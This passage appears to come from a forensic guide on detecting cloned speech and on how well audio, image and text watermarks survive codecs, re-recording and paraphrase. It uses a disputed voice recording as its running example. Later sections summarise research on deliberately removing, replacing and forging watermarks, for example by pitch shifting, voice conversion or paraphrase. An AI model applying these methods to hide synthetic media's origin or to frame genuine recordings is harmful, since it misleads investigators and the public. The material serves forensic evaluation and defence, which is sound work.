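| Re-recording (Müller and colleagues) | 18.2% | about 11% | Rooms and devices |
| Online calls (Xue and colleagues) | 13.8% | 6.8% | Some of the calling services |
| Phone, Telegram, interviews (Tsutsumi and colleagues) | nearly 50% | under 2% | Recording conditions and cloning systems |
| Neural codecs (Abdullah and colleagues) | 24.1% | 12.8% | All seven codecs |

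These gains apply to familiar channels. They would have been smaller if the test had used a codec or room that the developers had not anticipated.

The last row also shows that a defence can reduce accuracy on other kinds of speech. PCL-NET trains on pairs of recordings, one compressed and one not, with a penalty for differences between the encoder's outputs for the two. The EERs in the row are averages over three test sets, and most of the improvement came from one of them, where the EER fell from 41.9% to 9.8%. On In-the-Wild, the EER hardly changed (23.5% to 23.4%), while on *uncompressed* speech from the same collection it rose from 8.3% to 18.0%. PCL-NET was also much worse than XLS-R-2B at detecting fakes from generators that use neural codecs, with EERs of 23% and 31% on two collections, compared with less than 4% for XLS-R-2B. Ignoring codec traces makes a detector less likely to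 mistake compressed human speech for a fake, but it also discards evidence that helps detect fakes from these generators.

Suitable training data can matter more than a larger model. In calls that Delgado and colleagues staged, a detector with 3.6 million parameters, trained on realistic phone recordings and other additions to the usual datasets, did better than detectors with 317 million parameters trained on those datasets alone. With the full training data, the small detector caught 89.4% of the directly connected fakes at a false positive rate of 1%.

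### Can any detector handle open conditions?

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) argue in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* that more data won't solve the problem. A developer has to cover many devices, rooms, codecs, speaking styles, languages and generators, and the number of combinations multiplies with each of these factors. Ten devices, ten rooms, ten codecs and ten generators make 10,000 combinations, and an eleventh generator adds 1,000 more. An attacker needs only one combination that the developer missed, and new conditions appear faster than anyone can record them. Berisha and colleagues call this growing gap "coverage debt".

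They add that even perfect coverage would leave some errors, because genuine and synthetic speech overlap more as generators improve and channels add noise.

For evidence, they reanalysed a detector's results on nine collections of genuine speech and more than 160 sets of fakes. Errors were fairly low for fakes from 2019 to 2022 but rose sharply for those from 2024. Errors were highest when the genuine speech came from meetings, interviews or social media, and lowest when people were reading aloud.

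The argument about combinations is too pessimistic if a detector can learn the effects of a codec and a room separately and then handle both together. *Teffic-Audio* offers some evidence for this. Its developers could cover only a tiny share of the possible combinations, but it had an EER of 1.45% on the pooled recordings of the 14 test sets in *Speech DF Arena*. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), who created this public leaderboard, had found that many detectors had high error rates on unfamiliar data. By August 2026, a commercial detector led the leaderboard with an average EER of 1.10%, according to Modulate's *Deepfake Detection* (2026).

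However, a good leaderboard result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the *Teffic-Audio* detector was trained on the official training portions of some of the same benchmarks, and ReplayDF is not among the 14 test sets. *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter competition, in which the test fakes came from 26 generators absent from the training data, and the genuine speech included recordings from phones, cars and smart glasses. The winning team reached an average F1 score of 90.7%, and the runner-up 86.7%. Detectors with these scores are far better than guessing, but still too error-prone to decide a case alone. *How Well Do Current Speech Deepfake Detection Methods Generalize* (2026) also reports large drops in performance across languages and real-world recording conditions.

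One experiment suggests that unfamiliar conditions compound each other. He and colleagues re-recorded about 185,000 synthetic Chinese recordings with 90 pairs of loudspeakers and recording devices. Their detector missed 3% of the fakes when only the generator was new and 17% when only the devices were new. When both were new, it missed 26%, more than the other two rates combined.

The sharp rise for fakes from 2024 shows that a detector grows out of date as generators improve. It doesn't show that retraining would fail, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Berisha and colleagues draw. Their point about overlap is sound, and King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, likewise concludes that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. But Berisha and colleagues don't estimate the minimum error rate, and a detector with a small, known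 error rate can still provide useful evidence.

Berisha and colleagues recommend using detectors to pick out suspicious recordings for further checks, rather than to make important decisions alone. This is sensible advice for a bank or a platform, which has to handle any recording it receives. An analyst with a single recording has an easier task, because the app, the room and the phones may all be known. However, the generator is usually unknown, and King calls detecting a new kind of generator a fundamental problem. For the kitchen recording, it is therefore worth adapting a detector to the actual channel, then testing it with each generator left out in turn.

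## Testing audio watermarks after degradation

Suppose the voice in the kitchen recording came from a tool that watermarks its output. The stage at which the provider added the watermark largely determines whether it is still readable after the audio has passed through the messaging app, the loudspeaker and the second phone.

### Adding a mark to finished speech

AudioSeal and another widely tested system, WavMark, add a mark to a finished waveform, so they work on speech from any generator. Their developers train two networks together by repeating four steps:

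1. The embedding network adds a quiet signal to a recording.
2. The training software puts the marked recording through a simulated channel, such as noise, a filter or a codec.
3. The detecting network tries to read the mark from the damaged result.
4. The software adjusts both networks so that the next attempt is more likely to succeed, with a penalty for changes that people could hear.

The mark therefore becomes robust mainly to the channels that the developers thought of simulating. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, trains a detector by minimizing the average of

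(1 − *D*(*C*(*x*)))² + *D*(*C*(*x*<sub>w</sub>))²,

where *x* is an unmarked recording, *x*<sub>w</sub> is its marked version, *C* is the simulated channel and *D* is the detector's score. This pushes the score towards 1 for unmarked speech and towards 0 for marked speech. Both versions go through the same channel, so the detector can't succeed merely by recognizing the codec.

WavMark hides a message of up to 32 bits in each second of sound, and the analyst compares the recovered bits with the expected ones. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) set the matching threshold before they measure survival. They allow unmarked content to match a given message at most once in a million times. If the bits recovered from unmarked speech were coin tosses, at least 30 of 32 would have to match. Of about 4.3 billion possible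 combinations, 529 have two or fewer wrong bits, which is roughly one in 8 million. Allowing a third wrong bit would raise the rate to about one in 780,000, which is over the limit. A 16-bit message can't meet the limit, because all 16 bits would match by chance once in 65,536 times.

A channel may bias the recovered bits so that they no longer behave like fair coin tosses. The analyst should check for this by running the detector on unmarked speech sent through the same channel. A poor detection rule can cause many false positives even without a difficult channel. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the built-in detectors of TrustMark, an image watermark, reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images.

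### Marking speech as a model generates it

Many speech generators produce a sequence of codes that a neural codec turns into sound. Moshi, a spoken conversation model, uses a codec called Mimi. For every 80 milliseconds of speech, Moshi generates eight codes, each from a table of 2,048. The provider can bias the selection of codes with a secret key, much as SynthID biases the choice of words.

*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (Lee, Jeong and Liu, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. The earlier method, KGW, began as a watermark for text. The key selects a quarter of all codes as a "green list", and the software adds 2 to the score of every green code before the model makes its random pick. In the simplest case, this multiplies the odds of picking a green code by e², or about 7.4, which raises a 25% chance to 71%. The detector tests for an excess of green codes.

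A text detector can read the words the model picked, but a sound file doesn't contain the audio codes the model picked. A speech detector has to encode the sound again to recover them, and some come out different even if nobody has touched the file. Every further pass through a codec changes more of them.

The codec tends to replace a code with one of a few others that sound similar. Redwing, the new method that Lee and colleagues propose, takes advantage of this:

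1. The developers encode, decode and re-encode 20 hours of human speech, and count which codes replace which.
2. They give every code a number, so that codes that often replace each other have similar numbers.
3. The secret key assigns a plus or a minus sign to every 80-millisecond frame. During generation, the software favours codes with high numbers in plus frames and codes with low numbers in minus frames.
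4. The detector encodes the recording and checks whether the numbers rise and fall with the signs.

If *b*<sub>t</sub> is the sign for frame *t* and *h*<sub>t</sub> the number the detector recovers there, its score is

*Z* = Σ<sub>t</sub> *b*<sub>t</sub>*h*<sub>t</sub> / √(Σ<sub>t</sub> *h*<sub>t</sub>²).

Suppose the signs for four frames are +, −, + and +, and the recovered numbers are 1, −2, 1 and −1. The numerator is 1 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 3, and *Z* is 3/√7, or about 1.1. On unmarked speech, *Z* has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score of 1.1 doesn't show that a watermark is present. On watermarked speech, the expected score grows with the square root of the number of frames. If the same pattern continued for 100 frames, or eight seconds, *Z* would reach 5.7, well above the threshold of 2.94 for Moshi.

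### What neural codecs do to a waveform mark

Juvela tested AudioSeal, WavMark and several new watermarks on 1,000 recordings of up to ten seconds. He made the new watermarks by adjusting a neural codec's decoder to leave a mark in its output. The last column below is for the version trained with Mimi and SNAC, two codecs with very low bitrates. Each figure is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

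| Channel | AudioSeal | WavMark | Trained with Mimi and SNAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| MP3, 32 kbit/s | 100% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Opus, 32 kbit/s | 100% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Reverberation | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbit/s | 62.7% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kbit/s | 2.2% | 2.2% | 62.6% |
| Mimi, 1.1 kbit/s | 1.3% | 0.2% | 83.6% |
| NanoCodec, 1.89 kbit/s | 0.9% | 0.4% | 77.2% |

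A detector that guessed at random would flag 1% of the marked recordings, so AudioSeal's mark has practically disappeared after compression with Mimi. But it survives ordinary compression very well. If the app in the kitchen case uses Opus at a similar bitrate, the original voice message would probably still have a readable AudioSeal mark.

Liu, Nikolic and Cernak (2026), in *CochlearMark*, offer an explanation for this difference. Their mark changes the fine timing of the sound wave, which filters, ordinary codecs and echo largely preserve. A neural codec at a low bitrate rebuilds the wave with different fine timing. With the neural codec EnCodec, 87% of their marks survived at 24 kbit/s, but only 20% at 6 kbit/s.

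Training with Mimi and SNAC helped the mark survive codecs that the developers had not used in training, such as NanoCodec. Juvela suggests that codecs which keep so little data force the mark into a more essential part of the signal. But the new mark was much weaker than AudioSeal after reverberation, and after a filter that removed everything above 4 kHz (69.4% detection, against 100% for AudioSeal). Passing the audio through three randomly chosen neural codecs in a row reduced the new mark's detection rate to 21.9%. In a listening test with 26 people, none of the systems sounded clearly worse than the original speech.

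The codec used in training can affect detection in unexpected ways. A version trained only with EnCodec detected 99.7% of marks after EnCodec compression, but only 21.0% in untouched recordings. A detector that finds a mark in a degraded copy may therefore miss it in a cleaner one.

### Repeated compression and lost alignment

Lee and colleagues put speech through the same codec up to eight times. They set each detector's threshold in advance to flag at most 1% of a separate set of unmarked answers from Moshi. After eight passes through Mimi, the Redwing detector still found the mark in 80.7% of 600 answers, compared with 8.3% for KGW. Detection of the waveform marks started near 100%, but a single pass through Mimi removed almost all of them. Even CRAW, a waveform mark trained to survive neural codecs, was gone after four passes.

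Mimi is a favourable test because the Redwing numbers for Moshi come from Mimi's own substitutions. The method also did well with three codecs not used in its design, where detection rates were 77.5% to 93.0% after eight passes. But results vary with the speech model. In speech from MOSS-TTS, a text-to-speech model with a different codec, only 35.9% of the marks survived eight passes through Mimi.

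The watermark is harder to detect in short recordings. After eight Mimi passes, the detection rate was 39.5% for answers of up to four seconds and 100% for the longest answers, which lasted 12 to 16 seconds. The disputed sentence in the kitchen recording has about five seconds of speech, so it is close in length to the answers with the low detection rate.

Poor alignment reduces detection even more. The Redwing detector divides the sound into 80-millisecond frames and compares each with the sign for that position. Shifting the start by 20 milliseconds misplaced every frame boundary, and the detection rate for Moshi fell from 95% to 25%. A shift of exactly one frame did not reduce detection, because the detector tries offsets of up to two whole frames. Speeding up the speech by 1% reduced detection to 17%, and removing half the recording reduced it to 2%.

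This problem can affect any recording of a loudspeaker. The friend in the kitchen started the second phone at an arbitrary moment, so its frames almost certainly don't line up with those of the original speech. An analyst who cuts out the disputed sentence and submits it alone can cause the same failure. Lee and colleagues suggest trying several starting points within a frame, but they haven't tested this. Each extra attempt also raises the chance that unmarked speech exceeds the threshold, so the threshold would have to be higher.

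### When unmarked speech sets off the detector

After eight passes through EnCodec, AudioSeal's detector flagged 82.3% of the marked answers and 75.3% of the unmarked ones, with 600 recordings of each. It was therefore nearly as likely to flag an answer without a mark as one with a mark. For Redwing, the rates after the same treatment were 85.0% and 0.3%.

The codec had raised AudioSeal's scores for all speech, but the detection threshold stayed the same. Mimi had a similar but smaller effect. AudioSeal's detection rate rose from 0.2% after one pass through Mimi to 22.5% after eight, but further compression can't have restored the watermark. After eight passes, the detector also flagged 10.5% of unmarked answers.

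The detectors did no better when Lee and colleagues ran them on 1,000 recordings of human speech, keeping the thresholds they had set on Moshi's speech.

| Unmarked human recordings flagged | AudioSeal | WavMark | Redwing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 4.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| After Opus, eight passes | 7.0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| After Mimi, eight passes | 42.2% | 0% | 0.7% |
| After EnCodec, eight passes | 79.1% | 0% | 0.5% |

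A survival rate is therefore uninformative without the false positive rate for the same channel. A detector that flagged every file would give a survival rate of 100%. A low false positive rate is not enough either. WavMark's detector, which requires a matching message, flagged none of these human recordings, but it also found none of its own marks after eight passes through Mimi or EnCodec.

A different threshold might make AudioSeal usable again in some cases. In Juvela's test, marked and unmarked speech went through the same codec. After one pass through EnCodec at 6 kbit/s, AudioSeal's detector still found 62.7% of marks, with 1% false positives under those conditions. Some evidence can therefore remain when the usual threshold no longer works. To find a better one, the analyst must know the channel and see the detector's scores. If a provider's checker gives only a verdict, the analyst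 can't change the threshold, but can still submit unmarked recordings from the same channel and count how many it flags.

### Marks inside a codec's representation

Some developers add the mark to the latent representation, the list of numbers that a neural codec's encoder produces from the waveform before the codec converts them to codes. DeltaMark, the system in Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger's *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), changes those numbers slightly and lets EnCodec's decoder turn the result into sound without looking up any codes. A given 16-bit message always produces the same change, regardless of the speech.

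A codec discards changes to the audio that it treats as irrelevant, so watermark training has to find changes that the codec keeps. Brulec and colleagues found that after EnCodec compression at 24 kbit/s, 46% of a trained change remained in its original direction, compared with 24% of a random change of the same strength. They report detection rates alongside false positive rates.

| Channel | DeltaMark: marked / unmarked flagged | AudioSeal: marked / unmarked flagged |
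|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 24 kbit/s, four passes | 89.3% / 2.8% | 11.2% / 0% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbit/s | 92.5% / 1.5% | 60.5% / 3.0% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 kbit/s | 7.3% / 1.4% | 26.9% / 7.6% |
| TiCodec | 6.9% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% |
| White noise, 20 dB | 99.7% / 15.1% | 52.0% / 0% |

DeltaMark detected 99.7% of marked recordings in noise, but the noise also triggered the detector on about one in seven unmarked recordings. The message was more easily lost than the mark. After four passes through EnCodec, the system recovered all 16 bits from only 24.6% of the marked recordings. An analyst might then be able to tell that a provider marked the speech, but not which model or user the message identified.

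*NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) spreads a 16-bit message over all eight layers of SpeechTokenizer's representation. Its detection measure runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. After speed changes of up to 20%, NeuMark scored 0.90, while AudioSeal and WavMark scored 0.51. After compression with WavTokenizer, a codec that uses a single codebook, NeuMark scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

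In these systems, making the watermark more robust usually lowers sound quality. PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality, is about 4.6 for a perfect copy. Hu and colleagues raised the share of bits recovered after EnCodec from 78.8% to 97.1% by training more heavily on that codec, but PESQ fell from 3.73 to 3.43. When they reduced the sampling rate to 16 kHz before using EnCodec, recovery was close to chance. DeltaMark had a PESQ of 3.32, compared with 4.48 for AudioSeal, but much of that loss comes from EnCodec itself, which scored 3.89 with no watermark. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Its watermark survived better when a network rebuilt the speech but slightly worse after severe compression or cropping, and its PESQ was 3.03.

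Another place to put a watermark is the mel-spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time that many text-to-speech systems produce before the waveform. In *MelShield*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) add a keyed pattern there. They recovered every bit after MP3 compression at 128 kbit/s and more than 95% of bits in noise at 20 dB. Reading the mark requires both the secret key and the mel-spectrogram that the system stored when it made the speech, so an outside analyst would have to ask the provider to run the check.

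### Marks after real re-recording

Few studies have measured what happens when marked speech is played aloud. In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) played five clips from each of nine watermarking systems through a laptop speaker and recorded them with a laptop microphone. Four of the systems give a probability that a recording carries the mark.

| System | 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
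| AudioSeal | 0.07% | 1.25% | 4.36% |
| WavMark | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SilentCipher | 8.98% | 8.57% | 0% |
| audiowmark | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With five clips per system, a figure such as 0.07% must be an average of the detector's probability scores, not the share of clips detected. WavMark worked perfectly at half a metre, including with a different microphone or loudspeaker, but failed completely at 2.5 metres. Timbre, which doesn't produce a probability score, did best overall. The researchers recovered more than 80% of its message bits at 2.5 metres, but not at 5 metres.

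The test is too small to give reliable rates, and Wen and colleagues report no re-recordings of unmarked speech. But it does show that simulated reverberation can be a poor guide to real playback. Lee and colleagues found AudioSeal's mark in 100% of recordings with 0.6 seconds of simulated reverberation, and Juvela found it in 81.7%. Real playback also involves a loudspeaker, a microphone and background noise, and in this test AudioSeal's scores were close to zero.

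*DeAR* (2022) trains a watermark to survive re-recording, which it simulates as a combination of echo, noise and a filter that keeps only a middle band of frequencies. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) reports 97% detection accuracy for a mark designed for smartphone calls, with 95% in homes and 98% outdoors. A mark made for such conditions may do much better than AudioSeal did on the laptops. But these accuracy figures combine misses and false alarms, and they apply only to speech that carries this mark.

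### Which mark survives which channel

Lee and colleagues tested a waveform mark and a mark in the codes using speech from Moshi and thresholds set in the same way, so the two can be compared directly.

| Change to the recording | AudioSeal detected | Redwing detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% |
| MP3 at 64 kbit/s, eight passes | 100% | 94% |
| Opus at 24 kbit/s, eight passes | 76% | 91% |
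| Simulated reverberation, 0.6 seconds | 100% | 94% |
| White noise, 10 dB | 92% | 38% |
| Pitch raised by one semitone | 1% | 78% |
| Speed raised by 1% | 0% | 17% |
| Start shifted by 20 milliseconds | 100% | 25% |
| Half the recording removed | 83% | 2% |

The two designs fail under nearly opposite conditions. A waveform mark survives cropping and a late start, but a small change of pitch erases it, whether or not the change was meant to remove it. A mark in the codes survives pitch changes and neural codecs but needs intact timing. Lee and colleagues suggest using both in the same speech, though nobody knows yet whether one would interfere with the other. Latent marks are harder to classify. DeltaMark survived MP3, EnCodec and DAC but not TiCodec, while NeuMark survived speed changes that defeated the waveform marks. Their developers and Redwing's tested only digital processing, so nobody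 has measured whether any of the three survives being played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded.

For the kitchen recording, the analyst can start by submitting the whole file to the provider's reader at its original speed and pitch. The analyst can also submit the disputed sentence by itself, but only as an additional test. The analyst can then put marked and unmarked test files through the same channel, with the two phones at the distance the witnesses describe. If the reader finds the mark in most of the marked files and hardly any of the unmarked ones, its result on the disputed file is worth reporting. If it finds no mark in the marked test files, its failure to find one in the friend's recording is not evidence of where the voice came from.

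## Judging deliberate removal and forgery in audio, images and text

The friend who recorded the voice message in the kitchen had no reason to erase a watermark, but whoever made the clone may have had a reason to, and could have processed the message before sending it. If so, survival rates for ordinary codecs and rooms would not reliably predict whether the watermark should still be there.

### When someone chooses the channel

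If nobody is trying to defeat the check, an analyst can average a mark's survival over the channels that the file might have passed through. Someone who wants to hide the origin will look for a channel that removes the mark and leaves the content usable. If *s*(*c*) is the share of marks that survive channel *c*, and *p*(*c*) the probability that the content went through it, the relevant figures are

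- ordinary handling: Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c*)*s*(*c*)
- deliberate removal: the lowest *s*(*c*) among channels that leave the content usable.

A watermark's average survival rate can be far higher than its survival rate against someone who picks the most effective attack. *SERUM* (2026) presents an image watermark that a model adds during generation. In tests at a false positive rate of 1%, more than 99% of marks survived four kinds of regeneration, in which another model rebuilds the picture. Two harsher kinds left 90.8% and 88.5%, and turning the image into a video left 58.2%. These seven rates average above 90%, but someone who knew them and wanted to remove the mark would turn the image into a video.

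The lowest detection rate in a test can still be too optimistic, because people can combine several kinds of processing or invent new ones. It can also be too pessimistic, because many people won't know which kind removes the mark. A public checking page makes this easier to find out, since anyone can use it to see whether a mark is still there.

Benchmarks often test only ordinary handling, not deliberate attacks. Kazempourradi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own watermark results. They also cite earlier work in which small, calculated changes to an image defeated a detector and were less visible than those made by JPEG compression.

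### Removing audio watermarks

*SoK*, the study that played watermarked clips through a laptop, mostly tested digital removal. It surveyed 22 audio watermarking schemes and tested the nine that could be reproduced from public code. The tests applied 22 kinds of processing, in 109 variants, to speech and singing. They assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the watermark and had no access to its detector. None of the nine schemes survived all of the processing.

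For the digital changes, the researchers counted only results that still scored at least 4 (high quality) or 3 (moderate quality) on ViSQOL, an automatic estimate of sound quality. The table gives the share of message bits the detectors recovered, where guessing would give 50%.

| Class of processing | Message bits recovered |
|---|---|
| Change of pitch | Under 60% for all nine schemes, at high quality |
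| Change of duration | Under 50% for most schemes, but over 80% for Timbre, WavMark and Patchwork |
| Loss of high frequencies | Under 60% for many schemes, but over 80% for AudioSeal, Timbre and two others |
| Loss of low frequencies | Over 80% for most schemes |
| Voice conversion | About 50% for all the schemes tested |

Voice conversion rebuilds speech in a chosen voice, and its cost in quality is harder to judge. Marked speech had an average ViSQOL score of 4.87 and a PESQ score of 4.17. After the best conversion, the scores were 4.04 and 2.33. The study describes such losses as insignificant because it accepts any score above half the original, which is a generous standard. In a quiet room, a listener might well notice a PESQ of 2.33, but a second phone recording in a noisy kitchen could hide the damage. Replacing the speech with new output from a text-to-speech system cost more, with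 ViSQOL scores between 1.81 and 2.75. (Two of the study's speaker-similarity scores for text-to-speech exceed 1, the highest value that measure can take, so those figures need checking.)

Timbre was an exception in that its mark carried over into new speech when the researchers trained text-to-speech systems on marked recordings. The detector read the mark in the new speech almost perfectly. This could help a singer whose recordings someone has used without permission. It also means that a Timbre mark in a clip may identify the recordings used to train a voice clone instead of the tool that made the clip.

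A provider can't repair a mark in files it has already released. If someone finds a way to remove the mark next year, the method will also work on this year's recordings.

### Replacing and forging marks

A mark can also identify the wrong source. *Yours or Mine?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested adding a second message to speech that already had an AudioSeal, Timbre or WavMark message. When both messages used the same scheme, the detector failed to recover the original in at least 99.8% of recordings and read the new one correctly every time. When the second message used a different scheme, the original usually remained readable, because the schemes change different properties of the sound.

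Yao and colleagues replaced the original watermark message in at least 98.4% of recordings, even without the official software's internal values, by training their own versions of each scheme. Versions of Timbre trained on different data put their marks in similar parts of the spectrum. These schemes also lack the kind of secret key that older watermarks often used to control where the mark goes.

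The study counts a replacement as successful if even one bit of the old message is wrong. That criterion is lenient, but for AudioSeal about half the bits were wrong, which is what guessing would produce. Attackers who did not know the scheme could also succeed, with some loss of sound quality, though the study's text and summary table are inconsistent about which version of the attack reduced quality more.

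A replaced message would attribute the kitchen recording to the wrong model or user. A forged mark on a genuine recording could do more harm. If the politician really spoke the words, a supporter could add a provider's mark to the recording and cite the provider's checker as evidence that it was fake.

Removal makes a negative result weaker evidence, and forgery does the same to a positive result. In a made-up example, the two propositions are that provider X's tool made the recording and that it did not. Without tampering, the detector finds 90% of marks and falsely reports a mark in one in a million unmarked recordings.

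| Assumption | LR if a mark is found | LR if none is found |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 900,000 | 0.10 |
| Half of those who use the tool remove the mark | 450,000 | 0.55 |
| One in 1,000 recordings from elsewhere has a forged mark | about 900 | 0.10 |

If people may have removed marks deliberately, a missing mark is almost no evidence either way, but a mark that is present is still strong evidence. Forgery doesn't change the value of a missing mark as evidence, but it reduces the LR for a mark that is present by a factor of 1,000. The false positive rate of one in a million then matters little, because a mark on a recording from another source is more likely to be forged than to be a false positive. A laboratory can measure the reader's error rate, but not how often people forge marks in disputes like this one. The analyst should therefore treat forgery as a separate proposition and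 state that the high LR assumes nobody forged the mark.

Text marks can also be forged. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) inferred part of the hidden pattern of KGW, the "green list" watermark, from a model's output, which let people write text that set off the detector. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, so the detector almost always rated the forgeries as more AI-like than the model's own text.

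Some designs make forgery harder. In *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026), attacks could remove marks embedded in an image model's codes, but could not forge them without the verifier's exact encoder. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) builds text marks on digital signatures. It guarantees detection only when a document contains a long enough copied stretch of the model's text, whatever surrounds it. A genuine mark may therefore come from one paragraph in a document that a person otherwise wrote.

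### Screenshots, regeneration and paraphrase

Images and text go through channels that resemble those for audio, but the same everyday action can do very different damage.

| Change | Audio | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new digital copy | Codec or resampling | Screenshot | Copying and pasting, which leaves the words intact |
| Capture from playback | Re-recording | Photograph of a screen | Retyping, which normally leaves them intact |
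| Lost alignment | Shifted start or changed speed | Rotation or cropping | Added or deleted words |
| Rebuilding | Neural codec or voice conversion | Regeneration | Paraphrase or translation |

A screenshot usually changes an image's size and compression and drops its signed metadata, but the image stays in digital form throughout. Photographing the screen adds the effects of a lens, glare and an angle, much as re-recording audio in a kitchen adds the effects of a loudspeaker and echo. Text watermarks have an advantage here because a person can retype a marked paragraph from a screen without changing a word.

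Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, tested 32 image watermarks against 34 kinds of processing, and no watermark survived all of them. Many recent marks survived moderate JPEG compression, blur and small crops, but rotation by anything other than a right angle defeated many of them. Regeneration did the most damage, especially to marks added to a finished picture, while some marks placed during generation held up much better. As in audio, adding a second mark of the same type usually erased the first, unless the two marks used different secret keys.

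Abud and colleagues calculated thresholds for a false positive rate of 0.01% by assuming that unmarked images yield random bits, so the true rates could be higher.

Among common changes to text, paraphrase damages watermarks most. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested three watermarks, including an open-source toolkit's version of SynthID. The detector found SynthID's mark in 59 texts before paraphrase and in only one of them afterward. Even in untouched text, it found only 20% of the marks, and it wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked text. A flag on an untouched text therefore had a likelihood ratio (LR) of only about 3.7.

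That result may not apply to Google's own system. *SAMark* (2026) reports that SynthID's mark was detectable in about 99% of untouched texts at a false positive rate of 1%, so the toolkit, text length or threshold must matter a lot. However, the studies agree that rewriting can make a mark harder to detect. In one test in *SAMark*, detection of SynthID fell from 23.8% to 10.4% as the rewriting became more severe. The study's own proposed mark, which depends more on meaning than on exact words, barely weakened. *VOW* (2026) found that none of the schemes it evaluated remained reliably detectable after paraphrase.

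Passive text detectors are vulnerable too. Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased passages several times and measured detection at a 1% false positive rate. Detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7% for the KGW watermark and from 100% to 60% for a trained classifier. Human raters judged that about 77% of the paraphrases preserved the content well.

### Must a determined person succeed?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that no watermark can be "strong". A strong watermark is one that nobody with limited computing power can remove without substantially reducing the output's quality. A "weak" watermark need only survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a small share of the words.

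Their proof has two main premises:

- **Judging quality:** the attacker can tell whether a changed output is still as good as the original.
- **Reaching other good outputs:** random small changes preserve quality often enough that a long series of them can lead to almost any other good output, and does so reasonably quickly.

A useful watermark has few false positives, so only a small share of all good outputs can carry it. If an attacker keeps changing a marked output while keeping it good, the result eventually no longer depends on the original and is about as likely to have the mark as any unrelated output. With a false positive rate of 1%, the mark would be gone about 99% of the time. A secret key doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never has to use the detector.

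The argument allows the meaning to change. A student who wants to hide the origin of an essay can accept any other essay that would get the same grade. Someone who needs a recording of a politician saying a particular sentence has fewer acceptable outputs, though many waveforms could still contain the same words in the same voice.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both premises on text. To see whether small changes erased all trace of a text's origin, they asked language models which of two starting texts the changed version came from. The models, used in turn, identified the right one every time, even after hundreds of changes. The best automatic judge of quality had an F1 score of only 77% against human judgments. Removal succeeded in 26% of attempts on average, and in about 10% once people had rejected the texts that had got worse.

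Those results undermine the premises more than the conclusion. For one combination of watermark and editing method, removal succeeded in 75% of attempts, or about 49% after human review. All the texts remained traceable to their origins, so a text can evidently lose its watermark long before it stops resembling the original. The 10% average also does not apply to someone who can choose the method, though the 49% is uncertain because reviewers read only 20 texts for that combination. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges of quality could make removal easier, as Zhang and colleagues had predicted for more capable models.

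The impossibility argument does not rule out weak watermarks. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves that a text mark can survive edits to less than a fixed share of the text if the model has enough freedom in choosing each token. That share is very small, so the guarantee does not cover paraphrase. In audio, the success of pitch changes and voice conversion suggests that a determined person can often remove today's marks, whether or not the argument's premises hold exactly.

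### When human and machine output become alike

Passive detectors face a different theoretical limit. Sadasivan and colleagues start from the total variation distance, *TV*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if human and machine output have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. A detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most *TV*. Adding up the best possible true positive rates over all false positive rates gives

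AUROC ≤ 1/2 + *TV* − *TV*²/2.

In the earlier example, where a channel gradually erased a trace, *TV* was the difference between the share of synthetic recordings with the trace and the share of human recordings with it.

| | *TV* | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 98% |
| After one pass | 0.32 | 77% |
| After two passes | 0.128 | 62% |

The bound is sound, but the premise that better models bring *TV* close to zero is open to dispute. Sadasivan and colleagues support it with an artificial language and with estimates for versions of GPT-2, an early language model, in which larger versions were closer to human text. They sorted all tokens into five groups to make the estimates feasible, which hides most differences between texts. The rise in detectors' errors on speech fakes from 2024 fits the premise, but may also reflect outdated training data. The limit applies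 only partly to watermarked output, because a watermark deliberately makes machine output different from human output, at least until someone removes it.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that an analyst may have more than one sample. If the distributions differ at all, *TV* for *n* independent samples taken together approaches 1 exponentially as *n* grows. The number of samples needed grows with 1/*TV*², where *TV* is the distance for one sample, so halving that distance requires about four times as many. They argue that longer texts help for the same reason.

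The trace example shows how much combining recordings can help. After two passes, one synthetic recording adds an average of only 0.052 to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A hundred independent recordings together add about 5.2, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 190.

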